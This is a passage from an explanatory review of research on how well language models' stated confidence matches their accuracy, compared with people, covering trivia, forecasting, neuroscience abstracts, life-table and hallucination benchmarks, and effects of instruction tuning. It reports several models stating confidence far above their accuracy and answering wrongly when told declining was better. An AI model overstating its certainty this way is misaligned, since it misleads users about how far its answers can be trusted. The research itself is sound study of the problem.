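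Sun and colleagues interpret this difference as a strong case of the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, the finding that people who are worst at a task overestimate themselves the most. They argue that a model estimates its accuracy from what is in its training data and cannot detect what is missing. By contrast, a person who sees the name of a Roman emperor in a question may realize that she knows little Roman history.

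The slopes are weak evidence for this explanation, because a slope divides a change in accuracy by a change in confidence, so it is steep when confidence varies little. GPT-4o's confidence had a standard deviation of 6 points, compared with 20 for people. A drop of one standard deviation in confidence went with a drop in accuracy of about 15 points for GPT-4o, 13 for o1 and 11 for people. If we spread out GPT-4o's confidence until it varied as much as people's (and lowered it to stay under 100%), its slope would fall from 2.65 to about 0.73, even though its answers and the order of its confidences would stay the same.

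Sun and colleagues also asked the models how likely their facts and their reasoning were to be correct, and multiplied the two percentages as a second measure of confidence. On the full set of questions, this measure varied more than the directly stated confidence, with a standard deviation of 8 points instead of 5 for GPT-4o. The slope fell from 2.57 to 1.54 for GPT-4o and from 2.77 to 1.64 for o1, while $R^2$ hardly changed. Much of the steepness therefore comes from how the models used the percentage scale, since the answers were the same.

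*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives an extreme example of this, an imaginary participant who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one, and so knows exactly which answers are wrong. The slope would be 100, which would be an enormous Dunning-Kruger effect on Sun and colleagues' reading. Llama 3.2 has the flattest slope of their five models, but its confidence is almost no guide to whether it is right.

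The term "Dunning-Kruger effect" usually describes a comparison between respondents, as in *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), which tested six models on questions about 37 programming languages. The weaker models overestimated their performance, while the stronger ones were closer to calibrated or even underconfident. Among the five models Sun and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 was likewise both the least accurate and the most overconfident, but four of the five averaged between 94% and 96% confidence. If every model reports 95% confidence, the least accurate one is necessarily the most overconfident, whether or not it is especially poor at judging its own ability.

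The steep slopes show that GPT-4o and o1 lowered their confidence far too little on questions they were likely to get wrong. A stated 90% from these models therefore needs a larger discount than a stated 100%.

### Football games and Oscars

Cash and colleagues found a much smaller difference between people and models in five experiments run between November 2023 and March 2025. They recruited people through Prolific and typed the questions into the ordinary chat windows of the most advanced free chatbots at the time. Each respondent, meaning a person or a single chatbot run, rated each answer and later estimated how many answers were right. The *calibration error* is the absolute difference between the estimated and actual number of right answers, averaged over respondents.

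In the first two experiments, people and models predicted future events. The first ran for ten weeks, and 502 people, about 50 each week, predicted the winners of American professional football games. ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, each made one set of predictions a week using a spreadsheet of earlier results. In the second experiment, 106 people predicted the winners of nine Oscars, each with five nominees, on the day before the ceremony. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each made 15 sets of predictions.

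| Task | Respondent | Right | Estimated right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points | 0.52 |
| Football | ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points | 0.55 |
| Football | Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points | 0.60 |
| Oscars (of 9) | People | 3.65 | 4.29 | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Oscars (of 9) | ChatGPT-3.5 | 5.20 | 5.83 | 1.30 | 0.75 |
| Oscars (of 9) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6.13 | 6.13 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

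In football, people's average estimate was only 2 points too low, but the average person was wrong by 16 points, because some guessed too high and others too low. The chatbots were about as well calibrated as people, or better, in both tasks. The football evidence is limited, however, to nine weeks of ChatGPT's predictions and ten of Bard's.

### Estimates before and after a task

In the third experiment, 164 people guessed what quick hand-drawn sketches showed, and ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each did the same task 30 times. After five practice sketches with the answers revealed, the people and models predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. They then guessed all 20 without being told the answers and estimated how many they had got right.

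| Respondent | Right (of 20) | Predicted before | Estimated after | Error before | Error after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 | 2.95 | 2.36 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 1.47 | 3.67 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | 9.10 | 13.47 | 0.74 |

ChatGPT-4 did as well as people at the task and predicted its score more accurately beforehand. After the task, people's estimates were more accurate and both chatbots' were less accurate. Gemini usually identified one sketch or none, but its average estimate was more than 14. Its AUROC was still about as high as people's, so it tended to give higher confidence to the few sketches it got right. This AUROC is less certain than the other figures because it is based on only about 28 right answers in 600.

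The last two experiments each gave factual questions with two possible answers to 110 people and to 100 runs of each chatbot. One experiment had 22 questions about popular culture that were hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The other had 30 questions about an unnamed American university, based on data that were not online. One asked whether the women's basketball team had a higher or lower grade average than the men's.

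| Questions | Respondent | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after | Error before | Error after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular culture (22) | People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 | 3.51 | 3.72 | 0.50 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 | 3.39 | 3.42 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 | 4.94 | 6.65 | 0.62 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 | 2.15 | 1.44 | 0.65 |
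| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 | 2.50 | 2.07 | 0.48 |
| University (30) | People | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 | 4.84 | 4.28 | 0.52 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 | 6.39 | 6.62 | 0.54 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 | 1.57 | 3.58 | 0.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 | 1.08 | 1.50 | 0.52 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 | 3.98 | 3.64 | 0.54 |

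Most of the models were overconfident on both sets. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the exception. It had the highest score on the popular-culture questions but still underestimated it. People also underestimated their scores on that set. After answering, they thought they had got an average of 9.69 out of 22 right, although guessing would give 11 and the rating scale for single answers started at 50%. This is a large example of the difference Gigerenzer and colleagues found between confidence in single answers and estimates of the total.

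Across all five experiments, Cash and colleagues count 24 comparisons of calibration error between models and people. The models did better in 13, about the same in 4 and worse in 7.

### One model run a hundred times

A hundred runs of a chatbot are not equivalent to a hundred people, as Cash and colleagues acknowledge, because a model tends to repeat its answers. When Sun and colleagues put their 10,000 questions to GPT-4o six times, it was either right every time or wrong every time on 92% of them. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, 87 people took a test and GPT-4 took the same test 87 times. Repeating the runs measures one model more precisely but does not add more models.

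Luck also contributes to the errors. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 22 popular-culture questions and estimated 11 right would still be off by almost 2 on average. About half of people's error of 3.72 could therefore occur without any misjudgment. A model that gives nearly the same answers in every run has less of this random variation.

The AUROCs in the tables pool all the people's answers, although one person's "70%" may mean the same as another's "90%". Pooling can therefore hide how well each person ranks their own answers. It should affect a model's AUROC less, because the answers come from repeated runs of the same model. When Cash and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each respondent and averaged the results, people's AUROC in the football experiment rose from 0.52 to 0.62, while Bard's rose only from 0.60 to 0.62.

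With pooled answers, the models discriminated better than people in 6 of 14 comparisons and worse in none. Scoring each respondent separately showed no overall advantage for either side: the models did better in 4 comparisons, worse in 4 and about the same in 6. The separate scores are less reliable because each respondent answered few questions, but they give a fairer comparison.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) and Cash and colleagues also warn, as Fleming and Lau did, that accuracy affects AUROC. People got 52% of the popular-culture questions right, barely more than they would have by guessing. Few of their right answers came from knowledge, so they had little chance to show that they could recognize when they knew the answer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got 73% right, so it had a much better chance to show this.

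### The felt ease of recall

Cash and colleagues explain the drawing result with psychologist Asher Koriat's theory of how people judge their own performance. People can use what they know about the task, such as which words are hard to memorize, and the conditions under which they did it. They can also use *mnemonic cues*, which are their experiences while answering, such as how easily an answer came to mind. A person who struggled with several sketches remembers that and lowers their estimate. Cash and colleagues argue that a chatbot can learn from text which tasks are hard but has no such experience, so doing the task does not help it judge its score.

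This account explains the results for the drawings better than those for the factual questions. On popular culture, both Claude models' estimates improved, but people's did not. On the university questions, people's and Haiku's estimates improved only slightly.

The direction of the changes was more consistent. After the task, people lowered their estimates in all three experiments, ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs every time, and Haiku lowered its estimate both times. Whether a change improved accuracy depended on the first estimate. Sonnet 3.5 had predicted too low a score on popular culture, so raising its estimate brought it closer, while people had predicted almost the right score and became less accurate by lowering theirs. People's lower estimates support the idea that they react to how hard the task felt, but this reaction doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

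The models' estimates may also have risen because the models based them on their earlier confidence ratings. By the end of the task, the chat contained all of a model's answers and its confidence in each, so if those ratings were too high, the estimate would be too. The token probabilities of a model's answers could serve the same purpose as ease of recall, and Cash and colleagues note that they predict fairly well whether a model is right. The models may therefore have made poor estimates because they failed to use this information, rather than because they had none.

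Several experiments could distinguish these explanations:

- Researchers could delete the confidence ratings from the chat before asking for the final estimate. If the estimate stopped rising, the ratings would be the likely cause.
- They could show the finished answers to someone who had not done the task. People who use their own experience of answering should estimate their score better than such an observer. A model without that kind of information should do no better than a second copy of itself reading the same answers.
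- They could make a wrong answer come more easily, for instance by mentioning it earlier in the conversation. People who rely on ease of recall should become more confident in it. If a model's token probability rose but its stated confidence did not, the model would have the signal without using it.

### Neuroscience abstracts and token probabilities

One large comparison used token probabilities instead of stated confidence. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from the abstracts (short summaries) of 200 neuroscience papers published in 2023. They paired each abstract with a version with altered results, for example by replacing "increases" with "decreases". People and models had to pick the real abstract. On average, 171 neuroscience experts got 63.4% right and 15 models got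 81.4% right. Counting only the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about each item raised the human score to 66.2%.

The experts chose an abstract and rated their confidence. The researchers inferred the models' choices and confidence from token probabilities rather than written answers. They fed each version of the abstract to the model separately and calculated its *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A low perplexity means the model assigns high probabilities to the text's tokens. The researchers took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice and the difference between the two perplexities as its confidence. For example, if the real abstract had a perplexity of 8.0 and the altered one 8.3, the model was right with a confidence of 0.3.

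This 0.3 is not a probability, so the researchers could not compare it directly with accuracy. Instead, they sorted the 200 pairs by the size of the difference, divided them into 20 groups and checked whether accuracy rose from group to group. It did for every model, and for the experts when the researchers sorted their ratings in the same way. Luo and colleagues call both the models and the experts "calibrated", but they mean only that accuracy rises with confidence. A model would meet this standard whether its accuracy rose from 60% to 95% or only from 51% to 55%. The test therefore cannot show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident, on either its right or its wrong answers.

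BrainBench does support one criticism of GRACE. The models tended to find the same abstracts difficult, with an average correlation of 0.75 between models, but the correlation between models and experts was only 0.15. If the same is true of trivia questions, questions written to mislead GPT-3.5 would also mislead other models while leaving people largely unaffected. However, the extent to which people and models have trouble with the same items varies by task. In Cash and colleagues' drawing experiment, people and ChatGPT-4 tended to be overconfident about the same words, with a correlation of 0.91. On the popular-culture questions, there was no significant correlation between people and any of the models.

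### Comparisons from 2026

In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people judged the logic of 32 online comments, half of which contained a fallacy. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same comments. All three models were more confident than people, with averages between about 4.0 and 4.7 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

The people's confidence was not a good guide to their judgment. Participants who saw a label saying that a human had written the comments rated the fallacious ones 3.35 out of 5 for logic, while those who saw no label rated them 2.40. Yet the people who saw the label were no less confident. The models' ratings hardly changed with the label. Ratings out of 5 are not probabilities, so these results cannot show whether the models' higher confidence was justified. Nahar and colleagues also compare confidence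 on comments with and without fallacies, not on right and wrong judgments.

*ConfidenceBench*, the test on which Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as a person, did use percentages. Its human tester had internet access and one minute for each of the 200 questions, and had the lowest expected calibration error in the study, 0.053 compared with 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate than the tester (76% compared with 70.5%) and was underconfident on average in all four categories of question. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released at about the same time, was severely overconfident. Newer models are therefore not all overconfident. However, one volunteer cannot represent people in general, and the published averages do not show whether Claude Opus 4.6's underconfidence came from low ratings on right answers, wrong answers or both.

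### Why GRACE found low confidence in right answers

Sun and colleagues' models were more confident than people when right, while the models in GRACE buzzed less often than people when right. One reason for the difference is how GRACE measured confidence. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's confidence averaged 95% when it was right, and an answer at that level would not have reached GRACE's 97% threshold. GRACE also used the product of token probabilities, which fell as answers got longer, unlike stated confidence.

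Confidence on right answers also depends on the kind of question and on overall accuracy. With two possible answers, a sensible respondent is never less than 50% confident, but a GRACE player could name anything with a Wikipedia page and might reasonably be only 20% sure of a right answer. To see the effect of accuracy, suppose a calibrated respondent gives half of her answers at 10% confidence and half at 50%. She is right 30% of the time, and her average confidence when right is only 43%. The models in GRACE were usually wrong until late in the question, so even if perfectly calibrated, they would have had fairly low confidence in many of their right answers.

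The studies also tested different kinds of people. Sun et al. and Cash et al. recruited members of the public, who did little better than chance on two of the tests and said "50%" for about a third of Sun et al.'s questions. GRACE's players had years of practice at judging when to answer, which could explain why they buzzed so often when they were right.

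## Tests of models alone: difficulty, and answering without knowing

Most tests of models' confidence involve no people. They can't show whether models are surer than people, but they cover more models and questions, and researchers can control how hard the questions are. Difficulty matters so much that the same models can be overconfident on one set of questions and underconfident on another.

### Eleven models on six sets of questions

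Michael and colleagues tested five reasoning models and six chat models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. The models gave an answer and a probability from 0 to 1 that the answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, they gave a probability for every option, and the researchers took the highest as the model's confidence. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% right. Weighting each model's published results by the number of questions gives lower figures, about 81% and 72%, but the same 9-point gap.

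These are the averages over all eleven models:

| Question set | Questions | Right | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT (reading passages) | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT (logic puzzles) | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 751 | 53% | 61% | +7 points |
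| HaluEval (ready-made answers) | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 points |

HaluEval, unlike the other tests, used answers that the models had not written. The researchers showed each model an answer, which was deliberately false about half the time, and told the model that the answer was its own.

On the two easiest sets, the models were underconfident in the strict sense that their average confidence over all answers, right and wrong, was below their accuracy.

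These averages also limit how confident the models could have been in their right answers, on average. On the SAT questions, the models were right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 82%. Even if they had given 0% to every wrong answer, their confidence in the right ones would have averaged only 0.82/0.94, or 87%. A calibrated respondent with the same accuracy would have averaged at least 94%. OpenAI's o3 is a clearer case. It got 98% right with an average confidence of 76%, so it can't have averaged more than about 77% on its right answers. These limits are better evidence of underconfidence in right answers than GRACE's buzzes, which depended on a threshold.

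The way the researchers asked for confidence may have contributed. On both easy sets, the models had to divide their confidence among four options, and Tian and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 for several guesses lowered its overconfidence. But most models were far too confident on the LSAT questions, which used the same method with five options.

The LSAT average combines two very different groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and two Gemini 2.5 models got 95% to 97% right, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven models got 37% right, with an average confidence of 78%. Both groups answered the same questions, so the difference depended on how hard each model found them. The sample is small because Michael and colleagues kept only the 86 of 230 questions for which every model gave a usable reply.

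### Predicting an age at death

Question sets usually differ in more than difficulty. A logic puzzle and a science question test different abilities, and either might have appeared in a model's training data. Michael and colleagues therefore designed LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives the model an American's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which that person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider range makes the question easier.

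The researchers didn't need any real deaths to score the answers. They used the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which give the chance that a person of each sex and age dies within the year. If $q_i$ is that chance at age $i$, and $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from the current age to age $i$, then the probability that a guess $k$ is within $r$ years is

$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

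Suppose someone is 100 and has a 40% chance of dying each year. A model guesses that they will die at 101, and the guess counts as right if it is within 1 year. The chance of death at 100 is 0.40, at 101 it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and at 102 it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. These add up to 0.784, so the guess has a 78% chance of being right, and a model that states 60% confidence is underconfident by 18 points.

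In LifeEval, every answer has a known probability of being right, so luck in measured accuracy can't create a hard-easy effect as it can in ordinary tests. The models still showed the effect. With a radius of 1 year, they averaged 34.2% confidence and had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a radius of 20 years, they averaged 80.5% confidence and had a 92.0% chance. Random error in confidence could still produce this pattern.

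Reasoning models did much better than chat models:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Extra overconfidence when the question is 10 points harder | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

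The best possible guesses would have had an average chance of 56.8% of being right, so both groups guessed ages almost as well as possible, but the chat models were overconfident. The oldest, Claude Haiku 3, averaged 80% confidence. Its overconfidence rose by 10 points for every 10-point increase in difficulty, which means its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

Some of the reasoning models may have had an advantage because they had memorised the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues checked for this by having Claude Sonnet 4 judge the reasoning in each response. It found clear use of specific table values in 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% from o3, but in almost none from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still had an ECE of 0.040. Memorisation therefore can't explain the whole difference between the reasoning and chat models. The reasoning models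 were also newer on average, so training to reason may not be the only cause.

Their advantage did not extend to every task. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence in HaluEval's ready-made answers, but only 52% of them were correct. Its ECE of 0.45 was the worst among the eleven models. On the LSAT questions, Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 81% confidence but answered 42% correctly.

### Whether people respond more to difficulty

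In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that models adjust to difficulty less than people do. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. When GPT-4o gave a confidence rating with each answer, its ECE was 0.03 on high-school biology, where it got 95% right, and 0.49 on expert chemistry, where it got 35% right.

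Xu and colleagues did not test any people, though. They compared the models with the students in Moore and Healy's 2008 experiment, who had answered different questions. Those students responded strongly to difficulty. Their average score was 8.2 points out of ten higher on the easy quizzes than on the hard ones, and their average estimate was 7.1 points higher.

Other human data make people's confidence look less responsive to difficulty. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 16 experiments, accuracy varied by 49 points and average confidence by only 21. The models in LifeEval were at least as responsive, since their chance of being right rose by 82 points from the smallest radius to the largest and their confidence rose by 46. But the confidence scale for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's two-option questions started at 50%, which left less room for confidence to vary. Without a test that gives people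 and models the same questions and the same scale, the claim that models respond less than people is plausible but not established.

### Asking for confidence without an answer

Xu and colleagues also tried separating the two tasks. In one prompt, the model read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly. In another, it answered them. For comparison, they also had models answer ten questions and estimate their score in the same prompt, and rate single answers in the usual way. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, the ECEs were:

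| Model | Rating each answer | Estimating after ten answers | Estimating without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

(The averages printed in the paper for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o are swapped. These come from the individual results.)

Keeping the answers out of the prompt seems to have mattered more than estimating a total, which did not produce most of the improvement on its own (middle column). This fits the drawing experiment by Cash and colleagues, in which ChatGPT-4 estimated its score more accurately before the task than after it.

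The method also worked for GPT-4o on open questions. Xu and colleagues drew 100 from each of two sets, one made of real Google searches and the other, SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions:

| Questions | Method | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | Rating each answer | 74% | 77% |
| Google searches | Estimating without answering | 74% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | Rating each answer | 31% | 87% |
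| SimpleQA | Estimating without answering | 36% | 25% |

With the usual method, GPT-4o was surer of its answers to the harder questions, although it got fewer than half as many right. Separating the tasks turned 56 points of overconfidence on SimpleQA into 11 points of underconfidence. (Xu and colleagues report an ECE of 0.06 for this last result, which can't be correct, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy.)

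Part of the improvement probably came from generally lower confidence, which helps on hard questions but hurts on easy ones. On college biology, Llama 3 got 90% right whichever way the researchers asked, but its ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.17 when it made its estimate without answering. Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that producing an answer takes up the model's attention and leaves it with a standard level of confidence.

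They then had the models play different people. All three models were more confident as an expert in the subject than as a layman, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Llama 3 and Claude 3 were also less confident as a woman than as a man. Xu and colleagues interpret these shifts as bias, which is reasonable for the difference between men and women. The layman's low confidence is harder to call a mistake. A real layman would do badly on expert chemistry, so a model playing one should perhaps predict a low score. The accuracy of the answers didn't fit the role. A model's stated confidence may describe the person it has been told to play as much as its own chance of being right.

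### Answering instead of declining

A model that answers when it could have said "I don't know" shows some confidence, even if it never states a number, so answering is a behavioural measure of confidence, like a buzz. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on this measure, built for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test asks for short, exact facts in fields such as law, medicine and software, for example the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models can't search the web. They are told that declining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if confident.

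Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The *hallucination rate* is then

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

It is the number of questions the model answered wrongly divided by the number it did not answer correctly. The test also has a *net score*, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly.

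In October 2026, the company moved to a new version with 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. The results page for the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how often each model was wrong:

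| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | about 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65–77% | 59% | 14–21% | 15–24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | about 4% |

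The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the rate for Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from their net scores of 48 and 67. The range for GPT-6.2 Astra is inferred from its rank, since only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% covers only the questions the model didn't get right, so this doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers were wrong. A very knowledgeable model can have a high rate and still be wrong fairly rarely. Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is about five times Gemini 4 Carbon's, but its share of wrong answers is only about twice as high.

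### Why the rate does not measure calibration

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is given 1,000 questions. It is 95% sure of its answer to 400 of them, 70% sure on 300 and 20% sure on the other 300. The instructions give no threshold for being "confident" enough to answer, so the model has to choose its own.

| The model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
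| Everything | 650 | 350 | 0 | 100% | 30 |
| When at least 50% sure | 590 | 110 | 300 | 27% | 48 |
| When at least 90% sure | 380 | 20 | 600 | 3% | 36 |

The model's confidence is the same in every row and is perfectly calibrated, yet its hallucination rate can be anywhere from 3% to 100%. As with buzzes, a high rate may come from high confidence in wrong answers or only from a low threshold for answering. The most cautious version has the lowest hallucination rate but not the best net score, because answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 50%.

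The rate resembles the false-alarm rate from GRACE, except that AA-Omniscience records no guess when a model declines. Some of the withheld guesses would have been right, but they still count in the denominator, so the rate is lower than a true false-alarm rate. The hit rate can't be calculated, so the test doesn't measure whether models withhold too many right answers.

The questions and settings also affect the rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50% for Gemini 4 Argon on the older set of questions. On the new set, its accuracy was almost the same, at 48%, but its rate was 4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) made the new set by removing questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting ambiguous ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% when it reasons at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

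In the first results, from November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 was among those that did not: it got 39% right with a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of the questions. A calibrated model that answers only when it is more than 50% sure will give more right answers than wrong ones. The other 33 models must therefore have been overconfident, or have answered questions when their confidence was below 50%. This argument no longer applies to the leading models of autumn 2026, which have net scores far above zero.

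No people took the test in these comparisons, so we can't tell from it whether models answer too readily by human standards. But the tendency to answer when wrong varies between models. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra came out within two months of each other, yet one gave a wrong answer on 4% of the questions it didn't get right and the other on 59%.

### Six recent models and three handwritten answers

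Some recent models' stated confidence is still an unreliable guide to whether they are right, at least on one unusual task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short answers to the students who had written them by hand: a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The students had answered the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models also stated their confidence in each match from 0 to 100. Guessing would get a third of the matches right.

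| Model | Right | Confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

The first two columns come from the plainest version of the prompt, and the correlations from four versions combined. Only Claude Fable 5 was slightly but reliably more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. From the correlation and the spread of its confidence, we estimate that its average confidence was about 68% when right and 66% when wrong. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives about 81% when right and 86% when wrong.

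GPT-5.6 Sol resembles Omar, who said "70%" every time. Its average confidence is within a point of its accuracy, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the mistakes. Most of the other models were overconfident, but Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 27 points in the plain version, another case of strict underconfidence on a task a model finds easy. A small change in the prompt could have hidden this. When Lee added that the answers came from "a community-college biology final", the model's accuracy fell to 69%, close to the 68% confidence it averaged over the four versions.

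These correlations come from thousands of responses but only three texts. Each model saw the same texts repeatedly, so a single persistent mistake could make its correlation negative. If a model always gives the boy's answer to the woman, and is slightly surer about that text than about the others, it will look surer when wrong. Some models also hardly varied their confidence, leaving little variation to correlate; DeepSeek V4's confidence had a standard deviation of only 5 points.

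Lee also chose the texts because they go against stereotype. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously ("I am unsure if I am happy"), while the 45-year-old wished for hockey season tickets. Like the GRACE questions, these texts are better for studying how models go wrong than for estimating how often they do. The same clues might well mislead people, but Lee did not test any people on the texts.

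## How training and internal processing shape confidence

A base model is trained to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Like the Brier score, this penalty is a proper scoring rule, so the model scores best on average when its probabilities match how often each token follows. This training therefore encourages calibration, at least in token probabilities. Later training often scores whole answers by whether people like them or whether they are correct, and those scores don't require probabilities to match accuracy.

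*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. It measured confidence as the probability of the answer letter. The tuned versions answered once with the base model's plain prompt and once in the *chat format*, which marks text as coming from the user or the assistant.

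| Model | Right: base | Right: tuned, chat | ECE: base | ECE: tuned, plain | ECE: tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

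On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE. The damage varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B lost little, while Gemma 3 4B got 58% right with an ECE of 0.42, which fits a model that gives nearly every answer a probability close to 100%. Such a model is certainly not underconfident when it is right. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but Gemma's Brier score of 0.416 is only possible if they scored the chosen answer alone.)

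Asking the models directly did not remove the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. For P(True), the probability of the token "True", the average ECE rose from 0.10 in the base models to 0.29 in the tuned models in the chat format. For stated percentages, it rose from 0.39 to 0.61. Three of every four options were wrong, so these figures mainly reflect confidence in wrong answers.

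### Whose answer it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed tuned models the same answer in two places, either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own:

| Method | Extra confidence in "own" answer | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
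| Stated phrase | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in its "own" answers, by 8 to 22 points.

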